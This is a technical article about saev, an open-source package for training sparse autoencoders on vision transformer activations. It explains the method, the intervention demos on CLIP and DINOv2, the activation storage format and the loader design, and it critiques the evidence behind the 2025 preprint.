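# saev: software for training and testing sparse autoencoders on vision transformers

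## Vision transformers, sparse autoencoders and the first version of saev

saev is an open-source Python package for studying what vision transformers have learned. A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares. saev trains a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the numbers that the ViT computes along the way. The aim is to rewrite those numbers as a short list of visual patterns that a person can recognise, such as feathers or sand. Samuel Stevens of Ohio State University is the main developer. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used the package to inspect such patterns inside two well-known models and to change them.

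### From an image to activations

A ViT that uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels cuts a 224 by 224 pixel colour image into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these values into a vector, which in the mid-sized model ViT-B/16 also happens to have 768 entries. The model then adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also includes one more vector, the [CLS] token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image.

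These 197 vectors pass through 12 layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between the vectors, and then a small network transforms each vector separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vectors. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is an activation. One image therefore gives 197 activations per layer, the figure Stevens used in the package's first documentation, *Module saev*. The number varies with patch size, since an image divides into 49 patches if they are 32 pixels wide and 256 if they are 14 pixels wide.

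The attention steps move information between patches, so a pattern in the activations at one patch can depend on pixels in other patches. For example, a late activation at a patch of sky can carry information about the bird next to it.

The two ViTs that matter most for saev's early history are CLIP and DINOv2. OpenAI trained CLIP on pairs of images and texts. *Prisma* (2025), a paper on another open-source toolkit for looking inside vision models, describes the method as contrastive learning, which gives matching pairs similar vectors. Meta trained DINOv2 on images alone.

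### Why single neurons are hard to read

A researcher can try to interpret each of an activation's 768 entries, loosely called neurons, by collecting the images that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Often they have nothing in common. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) shows semantically unrelated top images for a neuron in the last layer of DINOv2. This tendency of a single neuron to respond to unrelated things is called polysemanticity.

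Suppose a model has two neurons and represents feathers by the direction (1, 1) and sand by the direction (1, −1). The first neuron's value rises for both, so it cannot distinguish them on its own. But the two directions are perpendicular, so anyone who knew them could tell feathers from sand without error. If the model also represents a third concept, its direction cannot be perpendicular to both of the others, because all three lie in a plane. The concepts then interfere with each other a little, which does limited harm as long as few of them occur together in one patch.

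Superposition is the storage of more concepts than there are neurons, along overlapping directions. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes it as efficient for compression but says it makes individual neurons uninterpretable. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the same layer can contain both clean neurons, which represent a single feature, and neurons that mix several, possibly because the most frequent or important features get neurons of their own.

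Stevens and colleagues made the same criticism of network dissection, an older method that uses labelled images to match neurons to concepts. They argued that it struggles when one concept spans several neurons or one neuron responds to several concepts. Researchers need the list of directions but don't have it in advance, so an SAE tries to learn it from the activations.

### The sparse autoencoder

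The first version of saev used the ReLU autoencoder, a design that researchers at Anthropic had already applied to language models. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for one activation, a vector of $d$ numbers, and let the SAE have $n$ features. Three equations define it:

$$\mathbf{h} = W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$$

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{h})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(\mathbf{x}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

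The first line is the encoder. It subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$, a vector of $d$ numbers that starts out as the average activation, so the features only need to describe how $\mathbf{x}$ differs from the average. $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $n$ rows, one per feature, and each row measures how far $\mathbf{x}$ points in that feature's direction. The encoder bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ adds a number to each measurement, and a negative bias works as a threshold.

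ReLU sets every negative number to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result, $f(\mathbf{x})$, holds the strength of each feature, and most strengths should be zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, sums the products, and adds back $b_{\text{dec}}$. Its output $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction of $\mathbf{x}$.

In the preprint $d$ was 768 and $n$ was 24,576, which is 32 features for every dimension. With so many features available, an SAE could copy its input without finding anything of interest. The training loss therefore has two parts:

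$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{S}(f(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first part of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the use of features, and the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The natural measure for $\mathcal{S}$ would be L0, the number of features with a strength above zero. Gradient descent cannot use L0 because a tiny change in a strength of, say, 1.5 does not change the count, so there is no slope to follow. L1, the sum of the strengths, does have a slope, and minimizing it pushes every active strength towards zero. Stevens and colleagues therefore trained with L1 and named L0 as the measure for choosing among finished SAEs. In practice, they tried three values of $\lambda$ and three learning rates, and also inspected the learned features to choose among the results.

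Halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. saev prevents this by resetting each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ to length 1 after every update.

### A worked example

Let $\mathbf{x} = (2, 1)$ and let the SAE have three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Each feature has the same direction in the encoder and the decoder. Each encoder bias is −0.5 and the decoder bias is zero.

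The encoder measures 2, 1 and −2 along the three directions. Adding the bias gives 1.5, 0.5 and −2.5, and ReLU sets the last to zero, so the strengths are (1.5, 0.5, 0). The decoder adds 1.5 × (1, 0) and 0.5 × (0, 1) and returns (1.5, 0.5). The error is (0.5, 0.5), and L0 is 2 because two features are active. The third feature is active only when the first coordinate is below −0.5. For example, the strengths for $\mathbf{x} = (-2, 1)$ are (0, 0.5, 1.5).

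At $\lambda = 1$, the bias of −0.5 lowers the loss even though it makes the reconstruction of (2, 1) worse. With a bias of zero, the reconstruction would be perfect, but the strengths would be (2, 1, 0), which add up to 3, giving a loss of 0 + 3 = 3. With the bias, the loss is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so training would favor the SAE with the worse reconstruction. L1 shrinks the strengths of features that should be active, even when this switches none of them off. L0 is 2 in both cases, which is why it is a clearer measure of sparsity. It has to be considered alongside the reconstruction error, though, since an SAE with no active features would have a perfect L0 of zero. The 2025 documentation, OSU NLP Group's *Package saev*, describes a notebook that plots the two against each other to help users decide which of several trained SAEs to keep.

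The training loss doesn't refer to human concepts, so whether sparse features match them has to be tested, and the evidence is mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, found that SAEs make the individual units of models such as CLIP considerably more consistent in meaning, on a benchmark built from a large user study. Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether the usual quality measures track interpretability. They had a language model guess a feature's meaning from captions of image patches, then had a language model use the guess to predict how strongly the feature would respond to patches of other images. The closer the prediction, the more interpretable they considered the feature. Standard measures, including reconstruction error and sparsity, did not correlate with this score or with one another. Both findings can hold, because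 SAE features can be easier to interpret than raw neurons on the whole even if a low L0 is poor evidence that any given feature means something.

Bağcı and colleagues instead criticize the reconstruction error. An SAE only approximates the activation, so a model that runs on $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ in place of $\mathbf{x}$ may behave differently from the original.

### Where the code came from

saev began as a fork, a copy of someone else's code that then develops on its own. The project description in PyPI's *saev*, the package's entry in the public index of Python software, gives the line of descent: Stevens forked the code from Hugo Fry, who had forked it from Joseph Bloom. Bloom's code was for language models, and Bloom and Chanin (2024), in *SAELens*, offer a library for the same purpose. Fry adapted Bloom's code to images and trained an SAE on the [CLS] token of a large CLIP model.

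The repository's commit history still shows the project's ancestry. Ecosyste.ms' *saev*, a catalogue record of the project, lists 497 commits (saved sets of changes): 317 by Stevens, 102 by Fry, 69 by Bloom under two accounts, and nine by Lucy Farnik and Slava Chalnev together. All of Stevens's commits fall in the last year of that count and everyone else's are older, which is consistent with the older commits having come with the fork. It is harder to tell from commit counts how much of the older code survives.

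SAEs on vision models already existed when Stevens started. The reading list in *Module saev* has five entries, and Stevens credits one of them, about an SAE on layer 22 of a CLIP model, as the first public work of its kind. Two others are about steering (changing features to change an image), and one is about writing radiology reports. Stevens marked three of the five as not yet read, so the list is working notes rather than a survey of the field.

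The fifth entry, *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2024), is the closest in method to saev. It describes eight SAEs trained on different layers of a CLIP model, each on 1.2 billion activations from 4.5 million images. The developers used all 257 vectors of each image, including the patches, whereas Fry had used only [CLS]. The patch vectors matter because a feature on [CLS] can show that an image contains something, but not where. The developers wrote that they had "not demonstrated anything to a high degree of rigor", and Stevens also noted the release's "Limited evaluation".

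Stevens and colleagues argued that vision research generally lacked a way to combine features that people can interpret with controlled experiments on whether those features drive a model's output. This is a fair criticism of methods that only produce pictures of what a neuron responds to. It is weaker as a criticism of the earlier SAE projects on steering, which did manipulate features. The first version of the preprint cites none of the vision SAE projects on Stevens's list.

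### Authors and funding

The preprint is by Stevens, Wei-Lun Chao, Tanya Berger-Wolf and Yu Su, all at Ohio State. On the project's website, Stevens and colleagues ask users to cite all four for the code, but the repository's citation file, dated April 2025 and reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, lists only Stevens. None of the other three appears among the committers. They may have contributed in other ways, but no public record ties any of them to a particular part of the software. In *How to Start New Projects with saev*, Stevens claims the role of main developer and describes the package as "co-developed with Jake Beattie and others".

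Funding came through the Imageomics Institute, which uses machine learning to extract biological information from images. The US National Science Foundation funds the institute under award 2118240. The Ohio Supercomputer Center provided computing resources.

### Six steps, three of them in software

*Module saev* was online by 26 December 2024, some weeks before the preprint. Stevens set out in it a procedure of six steps:

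1. Record a ViT's activations and save them to disk.
2. Train SAEs on the activations.
3. Visualise the features.
4. Propose trends and patterns in them.
5. Build datasets to test the proposed trends.
6. Confirm or reject the hypotheses.

Stevens says the package "helps with steps 1, 2 and 3". Step 4 is labeled "your job" and step 5 "your job, supported by code". Step 6 refers to a package named `probing`, which the documentation does not list among saev's modules.

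In the first step, the user names a model, the layers to record, a set of images and a location on disk. Four families of ViT worked from the start: CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP (another model trained on images and text) and masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images. By default, saev recorded the second-to-last layer and trained on 100 million activations in batches of 16,384, or about 6,100 updates. Papers from Anthropic and OpenAI recommend rescaling activations before training, but saev's code for this had a bug, and Stevens advised users to switch the rescaling off.

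In the third step, the software finds the 128 patches for each feature on which the feature is strongest. It saves the images they come from, without duplicates, and lays a heatmap of the feature's strength over each one. A small web application displays the results.

These exemplars can suggest what a feature represents, but they are poor evidence for confirming it. If a feature's top images all show the flanks of zebras, the feature could represent zebras, stripes or animal hide, and more images of zebra flanks would not show which. Testing it on images of striped shirts, zebra faces and brown horses would help distinguish these possibilities. In December 2024, users had to do almost all of this testing, steps 5 and 6, themselves. The preprint, in February 2025, added a more direct test, which changes the feature inside the model and checks whether the prediction changes with it.

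## The February 2025 preprint and demos for inspecting and steering features

An intervention is a test that changes a feature inside the model. In a short essay, Stevens (2024) argued for interventions and compared using saliency maps to watching objects fall without being able to drop one. Saliency maps mark the pixels that seem to matter most to a prediction. With an SAE, a researcher can turn down a supposed sand feature and check whether the prediction changes from "beach" to, for example, "ocean". This comparison slightly overstates the difference, since a researcher can also test a saliency map by covering the marked pixels. But covering them hides colour, texture and shape at once, while editing a feature is meant to change only one property.

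### The released autoencoders

Stevens and colleagues trained and released two SAEs, one on CLIP and one on DINOv2. Each has 24,576 features and was trained on 100 million patch activations from layer 11 of 12. The images came from ImageNet-1K, a standard dataset with about 1.2 million training photographs. CLIP splits each photograph into 196 patches, which gives about 235 million activations for the whole dataset, so its SAE was trained on fewer than half of them.

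The preprint's main text calls the DINOv2 model ViT-B/16, but the appendix calls it ViT-B/14 and describes a grid of 16 by 16 patches, each 14 pixels wide. The description that accompanies the released file, OSU NLP Group's *SAE for Meta's DINOv2 ViT-B/14 trained on ImageNet-1K Activations*, also uses ViT-B/14, which is almost certainly right.

The preprint and the bird demo's code also differ on rescaling. According to the preprint, training used activations scaled to length 1, but the demo passes CLIP's activations to the SAE unscaled. This fits Stevens's advice to leave the faulty rescaling off.

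Stevens and colleagues chose among their nine combinations of settings by inspecting the learned features. This is a reasonable way to find an SAE worth exploring, but if someone picks an SAE because its features look meaningful, a few striking features are weak evidence about the other 24,000, or about SAEs trained with other settings.

### How an intervention works

The preprint's procedure first saves the reconstruction error, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The researcher then changes one or more feature strengths $f$ to get $f'$, which the decoder turns into a new reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}'$. Adding the error back gives the edited activation, $\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}}' + \mathbf{e}$. The rest of the model runs once on $\mathbf{x}$ and once on $\mathbf{x}'$, and the researcher compares the outputs.

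Substituting the definitions gives a shorter form:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + W_{\text{dec}}(f' - f)$$

Changing only feature $i$ from strength $s$ to $s'$ adds $(s' - s)$ times that feature's decoder direction to the activation and changes nothing else. With no edit, $\mathbf{x}'$ equals $\mathbf{x}$ exactly. This avoids the problem Bağcı and colleagues raised, that a model may behave differently when it runs on reconstructions.

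Adding back the error also has a drawback, because setting a feature to zero can then leave part of it in place. In the earlier worked example, the activation (2, 1) had strengths (1.5, 0.5, 0) and a reconstruction of (1.5, 0.5), so the error was (0.5, 0.5). If we set feature 1 to zero, the decoder returns (0, 0.5), and adding the error gives (0.5, 1). The first coordinate falls only from 2 to 0.5 because the encoder bias had lowered the feature's strength from 2 to 1.5, leaving the other 0.5 in the error.

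A strength of −0.5 would remove the remainder and give (0, 1). But ReLU never produces negative strengths, so the SAE could not have computed a negative setting from any image. A large negative setting can also activate other features. Suppose the highest strength observed for feature 1 is 3, and we set it to −2 times that, or −6. The edited activation is (−5.5, 1). Running the encoder on it gives feature 3, whose direction is (−1, 0), a strength of 5. If the prediction changes, the cause could be either the removal of feature 1 or the strong activation of feature 3. A real SAE may not have a feature that points in exactly the opposite direction, but the later layers may still receive an activation unlike any they would get from a photograph.

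### The bird demo

The first of the two web demos lets a user apply this procedure to CLIP's classification of birds. Its source code is on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and small web applications.

CLIP does not output bird species by itself, so Stevens and colleagues trained a linear probe, a single linear layer that predicts labels from a frozen model's activations. The probe takes the final [CLS] activation and assigns a probability to each of the 200 species in the CUB-2011 dataset. It correctly classifies 79.9% of the validation images.

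The user starts with a photograph and selects one or more patches, for example on a blue jay's wing. The software runs the first 11 layers, computes the SAE's feature strengths at the selected patches, and ranks the features by their total strength across those patches. A feature weakly active on ten patches can therefore rank above one strongly active on a single patch. The software ignores any feature active more than 10% of the time and displays the top five of the rest, each with four exemplars and their heatmaps.

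The exemplars come from the same list of labelled photographs as the input image. If that list contains only birds, as its use with the bird probe suggests, a feature that responds to any blue surface would still have blue birds as its exemplars. The exemplars would therefore not justify a label as narrow as "blue feathers".

The user can then change up to three features, each with a slider from −10 to 10. The software multiplies the slider value by the feature's highest recorded strength and uses the result to replace the feature's strength at every selected patch. At 0, the slider removes the feature from those patches as far as the error term allows. At 1, it sets the feature to its highest recorded strength at every selected patch, and at −10 it goes far outside the range that the SAE can produce. The software adds the error back, runs the twelfth layer and the probe, and displays the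 new probabilities.

The edit changes only the patches, while the probe uses only [CLS]. The edit can therefore affect the prediction only through attention in the last layer, where [CLS] takes in information from the patches. By then, [CLS] has already gathered information over 11 layers. Some of it may concern the blue feathers, and the edit does not change it. The demo may therefore understate the property's influence, and an edit with no effect does not rule out that CLIP used the property in earlier layers.

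### What happened to the birds

The main example in the preprint is a blue jay. Stevens and colleagues selected its wing, found a feature whose exemplars suggested blue feathers, and suppressed it. The most likely species changed to Clark's nutcracker, which they describe as similar apart from the missing blue. The command for drawing the figure, in *Module contrib.classification*, contains the probabilities:

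| Species | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Clark's nutcracker | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| White-breasted nuthatch | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Florida jay | 0.07 | not listed |
| Great grey shrike | not listed | 0.11 |

The nutcracker was already in second place, so any edit that lowered the blue jay's probability far enough could have put it first. If the lost probability had been spread proportionally across the other species, the nutcracker would have risen to about 0.26, the nuthatch to 0.19 and the Florida jay to 0.12. The actual figures for the nutcracker and the nuthatch are close to these. The Florida jay, which is also a blue bird, would have been among the four most likely species at 0.12, but it is not on the list. This suggests that the edit lowered the probability of blue birds in particular, although one photograph is weak evidence.

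Another example involves a pattern, the black necklace across a Canada warbler's chest. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a feature that responds to such patterns, the probe's answer changed to Wilson's warbler, a similar species without the necklace. The preprint's text does not give the slider settings for any of these cases, so it is unclear how far the edits went beyond removing the features.

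Edits can also increase a feature. *Module contrib.classification* describes a local version of the demo for users who have trained their own SAE, with examples from a dataset of everyday objects. In one example, Stevens started with a picture of a sunflower and increased a feature that responds to pagodas and other traditional Asian buildings. The most likely class became lotus, and it changed to bonsai only after Stevens also increased a feature for potted plants. The pagoda feature seems to affect plant classes through a cultural association, which would be hard to guess from exemplars that show only buildings.

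### Removing sand from a scene

The second demo is about semantic segmentation, labelling every part of an image with a class such as "wall" or "sand". A linear probe labels each DINOv2 patch separately, using classes from the ADE20K dataset. It reaches 35.1 mIoU on the validation images. mIoU is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by the area they cover together, averaged over all classes. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that this score is below the state of the art, but consider it sufficient for studying how edits change the labels.

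In their main example, they selected the sandy patches of an image and used the SAE to find a sand feature. They then suppressed this feature in every patch, including those without sand. The probe relabelled the sandy areas as "earth, ground" and "water", and the other labels stayed much the same.

If the researchers had set the feature to zero, the edit would have removed nothing from most patches without sand, so their labels would have been stable almost by default. A negative setting pushes every patch away from sand, so it is more informative if a patch of sky keeps its label.

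Stevens and colleagues took the result as evidence that the features are "pseudo-orthogonal", by which they meant independent in practice, so that changing one concept leaves the others intact. The SAE's 24,576 directions cannot all be perpendicular in a space of 768 dimensions. Further examples remove a painting, a toilet and a bed from the predicted labels. In another, suppressing a feature for cars also removed a van, which shows that the name a person gives a feature can be narrower than what the feature responds to.

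### A measured test without published results

The repository contains a test that could show how often an edit changes only what it should, which a few chosen images cannot show. OSU NLP Group's *Module contrib.semseg* describes the test as one of the two main experiments in the preprint.

For each ADE20K class, the test sets a feature to −2 times its highest observed strength in all the validation images and counts the patches whose labels change. The target change rate is the percentage of patches originally labelled with that class that get a different label. The other change rate is the same percentage for all remaining patches. A good feature for sand, for example, should have a high target change rate and a low other change rate.

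OSU NLP Group lists four ways of choosing what to change:

- a random direction in activation space
- a random SAE feature
- a feature that the software selects for the class
- a feature that a person selects for the class

The random feature and random vector serve as controls, which the bird and sand examples lack. If changing a random feature removed as much sand as changing the sand feature did, the size of the change would explain the result better than the feature's meaning. For a fair comparison, the random vector has to be as long as the change made through the feature. OSU NLP Group's *Module contrib.semseg.quantitative* describes adding a random vector of length 1, which could be a much smaller change than moving a feature to −2 times its maximum, unless the code also scales the vector.

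The module has functions for the first three methods but not for the manual choice. It also pools the patches of all classes before calculating the rates, although the test's description specifies an average across classes. With pooling, good results on a few large classes can obscure poor results on small ones. For example, if an edit changes 810 of 900 wall patches and 10 of 100 sand patches, the pooled rate is 82%, but the average of the two classes is 50%.

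Neither the February preprint nor the documentation reports change rates. The preprint argues that an interactive interface has advantages over automated metrics because users can explore how features interact. The interface does allow this, but exploration cannot replace a success rate. Only later work included measured tests on ADE20K.

### Does DINOv2 lack concepts that CLIP has?

Stevens and colleagues also used the two SAEs to compare the models. In CLIP, they found features that seem to represent countries. One responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. Another responds to the Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols, but not to the Belgian flag. They also found a CLIP feature that responds to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoon crashes.

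They then looked for counterparts in DINOv2. The closest match for Brazil responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly showed lamps. The closest match for accidents responded to only some of the crash pictures. Stevens and colleagues concluded that training on text leads CLIP to learn abstract concepts that DINOv2 lacks.

The evidence that CLIP has such features is fairly good, because the researchers tested them on similar-looking pictures that should not activate them. The claim that DINOv2 lacks them has much weaker support, because the search covered one SAE, and a concept with no feature of its own in an SAE can still be in the model. It may be spread over several features or remain in the reconstruction error. A linear probe trained to recognise accidents from DINOv2's activations would be a more direct test.

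Another difficulty is that SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the features that vary between runs tend to lie in subspaces that recur. A subspace is a set of directions that can be combined, such as all the directions in a plane. The suggested explanation is that each run can learn different directions to describe the same region of activation space.

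For example, suppose a model represents accidents by the direction (1, 0). One SAE might learn this direction. Another might learn (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and represent an accident by activating both at a strength of 0.625, which adds up to (1, 0). Someone looking for a single accident feature would find it only in the first SAE, although both describe the same model.

Stevens and colleagues could have checked for this by searching several DINOv2 SAEs, including those trained with the other settings. Even if the difference remained, text might not be the cause, because CLIP and DINOv2 also differ in their training images and patch size.

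The preprint also suggests that the two models complement each other, which might explain why some systems that combine them outperform those that use CLIP alone. This is plausible, but none of the experiments combines the models.

### The revised preprint and the state of the demos

In November 2025, Stevens and colleagues revised the preprint. They removed "Scientifically Rigorous" from the title and described the demonstrations as qualitative and falsifiable, which fits the evidence better. The examples are qualitative because people chose the images, features and settings by hand, and falsifiable because anyone can try the same feature on another photograph and see whether the explanation still holds. The project's website still has the old title.

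Other people can only check the examples this way if they can run the software. Hugging Face lists both demos as "Sleeping", meaning that their servers have shut down for lack of visitors and should restart when someone opens the page. An earlier copy of the bird demo's page, Stevens's *saev-image-classification*, has the status "Running". Either demo could still fail after restarting. The bird demo loads every photograph from separate online storage, and OSU NLP Group notes that the server behind the segmentation demo depends on "a personal Cloudflare server". The instructions for running that server oneself are unwritten, with only "TODO" in their place.

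## How saev was rebuilt as a training framework in 2025

The two demos use SAEs that are already trained. In 2025, Stevens rewrote the code that stores activations and feeds them to the SAEs, for users who want to train their own.

The rebuilt saev still trains SAEs from activations saved to disk. The first version could also train several SAEs at once, as *Module saev* shows. The rebuild added a documented file format, faster loaders (the code that reads activations from disk) and a script that evaluates finished SAEs. OSU NLP Group now describes saev as "more of a framework, rather than a library". With a framework, users organise their work around its scripts and files rather than calling its functions from their own programs.

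### Why saev saves activations

The main drawback is the disk space required. OSU NLP Group's *Guide* gives the example of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1K. At 4 bytes per number, the activations of one layer take up about 723 GB, and those of all 12 layers would take up more than 8 TB.

Saving activations lets researchers train new SAEs without running the ViT again. This is worthwhile when they train many SAEs on the same layer, especially if they choose later settings after seeing the first results. For a single SAE, it avoids none of the ViT's computation. OSU NLP Group argues that saving activations matters because an SAE is a relatively small network that needs a very large number of activations. However, the SAEs in the February preprint have about 38 million weights, against 86 million parameters for ViT-B/16, and training also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic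 as a forward pass. A training step on one activation therefore takes roughly as much arithmetic as the ViT needed to produce it.

They may not need to store so much. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov found in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* that SAE quality depends mainly on the number of unique activations, and that beyond a certain point, reusing stored activations works about as well as adding new ones. Their experiments used language models, so the number needed for images could differ. Even without reuse, the preprint's 100 million activations would have fit in about 307 GB.

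### The storage protocol

Version 1 of the file format is dated 17 June 2025. OSU NLP Group's *Module saev.data* (2025) specifies it in enough detail to write a compatible reader in another programming language.

saev stores each set of activations in its own folder, named with a hash, an identifier computed from settings such as the model, the layers, and the location and number of the images. The same settings always give the same name, and changing any of them gives a different one, which helps prevent researchers from mixing up activations from different experiments. The hash does not cover the images themselves, so replacing the photographs in an image folder with the same number of other photographs would leave the name unchanged.

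The folder contains a file with the settings (`metadata.json`), a file that lists how many images each shard holds (`shards.json`), and the shards. Together, the shards form one large array with four axes, in this order:

1. image
2. layer
3. token, meaning a patch or [CLS]
4. the individual numbers of the activation

saev splits the array only between images, so all the activations of one image are in the same shard. By default, a shard holds up to 2.4 million activations, which comes to about 10 GB for a model with 1,024 numbers per activation.

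The fixed order lets a program calculate where any activation is without searching for it. Suppose we have saved one layer of ViT-B/16, including [CLS], and want token 5 of image 20,000. All counts start at zero, and [CLS] is token 0, so token 5 is the fifth patch.

A shard holds 2,400,000 / 197 images, rounded down to 12,182. Dividing 20,000 by 12,182 gives 1 with a remainder of 7,818, so the activation is in shard 1, at image position 7,818. The number of activations before it in the file is

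$$7{,}818 \times 197 + 5 = 1{,}540{,}151$$

Each takes up 768 × 4 = 3,072 bytes, so the one we want starts at byte 1,540,151 × 3,072 = 4,731,343,872. The program can jump there and read 3,072 bytes.

OSU NLP Group's *saev Sharded Activation File Protocol* describes version 2.0, which keeps this layout but replaces names such as "number of images" with more general ones such as "number of examples", since the format can also store activations from language models. Version 2.0 also records where the original images are, so that later scripts can display them, and can include a file with a label for every patch. Researchers can use these labels to check whether a feature matches a known category, such as "sand" in ADE20K.

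### Reading activations quickly

Once the activations are on disk, reading them is the slow part of training. *Guide* gives this as the reason for much of saev's design, and *Training a Sparse Autoencoder in less than 30 minutes* reports a similar result from rough measurements with a language model.

Stevens measured read speeds on the Ohio Supercomputer Center's disk of about 800 MB per second for sequential 1 MB blocks, but only about 22 MB per second for random 4 KB blocks. An activation with 1,024 numbers takes up exactly 4 KB, so a loader that fetches activations one at a time in random order is limited to the slower speed.

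The first loader did this and reached about 500 activations per second. A new one, designed to read in sequence, reached about 4,500. This cut one pass over a dataset of 128 million activations from about three days to 7.9 hours.

Stevens calculated that the pass should take about an hour, because the dataset was 2.9 TB and the disk could read 800 MB per second. The dataset's size may help explain why it took longer. One layer of 128 million activations, with 1,024 numbers each, would take only about 0.5 TB, so the files probably contained several layers. An example command in the documentation saves six layers. The protocol stores all the layers of one image next to each other, so a program that needs only one layer has to read or skip the others. Saving several layers together avoids running the ViT repeatedly, but it can slow training on any one of them.

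saev has separate loaders for training and for inspecting whole images. The shuffled loader is for training. Neighbouring patches often look alike, and a batch of 16,384 patches read in order would come from only about 84 photographs. The shuffled loader uses four threads to fill a pool of about a million activations, equivalent to more than 5,000 photographs, and draws the batches from there. The pool can be far from a random sample of the whole dataset, for example if the images on disk are sorted by class.

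To help users notice such problems, saev records how evenly each batch covers the images and the patch positions. One measure is the entropy of the image indices in a batch, divided by the logarithm of the number of images in the dataset. According to *Guide*, perfectly uniform sampling gives 1.0. But a batch of 16,384 patches can come from at most 16,384 images, so with 1.2 million images in the dataset the measure cannot exceed about 0.69, even when the loader works correctly.

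The ordered loader keeps all the patches of an image together, which suits heatmaps and other displays of whole images. Stevens first gave it several threads as well, but they finished at different times and delivered batches out of order. It now reads with a single thread, which keeps the order without extra code. A separate process reads ahead while the SAE works on earlier batches, so using one thread should slow loading only slightly.

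### Training many SAEs on the same batch

saev's other answer to slow reading is the parallel sweep. A sweep trains SAEs with different settings to find out which work best. saev loads each batch once and gives it to every SAE in the sweep.

The example in *Guide* combines three sparsity coefficients with two widths, 6,144 and 12,288 features, giving six SAEs. If each needed its own 7.9-hour pass over the data, the sweep would take about 47 hours. With shared batches, it could take 7.9 hours if the GPU has enough memory for all six and can train them as fast as the data arrives. Sharing also makes the comparison fairer, because all six learn from the same activations in the same order.

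Settings that affect the data, such as the batch size or dataset, cannot vary within a shared batch. If a user adds a second batch size to the example, saev splits the resulting 12 SAEs into two groups of six and reads the data once for each group.

The savings grow with the size of the sweep. The sweep in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) covers 24 combinations of learning rate and sparsity coefficient (six values of one and four of the other), with an autoencoder trained on 100 million activations for each. At 4,500 activations per second, 24 separate passes would take about six days, while a single shared pass would take about six hours.

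Saving activations and sharing batches partly solve the same problem. A program could run the ViT on a batch of images and pass the activations to 24 SAEs without saving them. Saved activations are more useful when a researcher wants to run another sweep later.

### Choosing an SAE and viewing its features

A sweep produces many SAEs for the user to choose from. A notebook plots L0 against reconstruction error using data from Weights & Biases, an online service for tracking experiments. The evaluation script calculates both measures and saves every feature's strength on every patch. It measures error as normalized mean squared error, which Beattie and colleagues define as the SAE's squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation. A value of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the average.

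*Prisma* reports that effective SAEs can be much less sparse for vision than for language, so a high L0 (the number of active features) is not by itself a good reason to reject a vision SAE.

Many features in an SAE are of little use. Some are dead (never active), and others are active on so many patches that their exemplars are unlikely to have much in common. By default, according to *Module saev*, the first version displayed up to 400 features that were active on between one in a million and one in a hundred patches, with an average strength between 0.1 and 10 when active. These limits can also hide meaningful features. Sky, for example, could easily cover more than 1% of the patches in a set of outdoor photographs. Users can therefore list features that saev should always include.

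Users can also set saev to pick exemplars by a feature's total strength across the image instead of its strength on a single patch. This favors images where the pattern covers a large area, so it would probably suit a feature for grass better than one for eyes.

The code for displaying exemplars is now in `contrib/`, the part of the repository for individual research projects. Stevens moved it there because there are so many ways to visualise features. The same directory contains the complete code for preprints, along with logbooks in which the developers recorded how they used and changed saev. An outsider can learn from the logbooks why an experiment took its final form, which published papers often leave out.

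### How saev compares with other packages

The best choice of package depends mainly on the model and on how many SAEs someone wants to train.

SAELens, by Bloom and Chanin, is the easiest library to start with for language models. Users can install it with one `pip` command and load many existing SAEs by name. Its SAEs work with activations from any PyTorch model, so it isn't limited to text. Decode Research's *Extending SAELens* explains that the training code is separate from the code that supplies activations, and names vision models as one possible use. But users have to write the code that supplies the activations, which saev already provides for ViTs.

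EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, made the opposite choice about storage. Its library sparsify, described in *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, computes activations during training and saves none of them. This makes the library practical for models and datasets whose activations would not fit on disk. Sparsify can also spread the SAEs for different layers over several GPUs. EleutherAI acknowledges that trying different settings is slower, because the model has to compute the same activations again. The library is for language models and supports TopK, which keeps only the *k* strongest features, but not the L1 penalty that saev started with.

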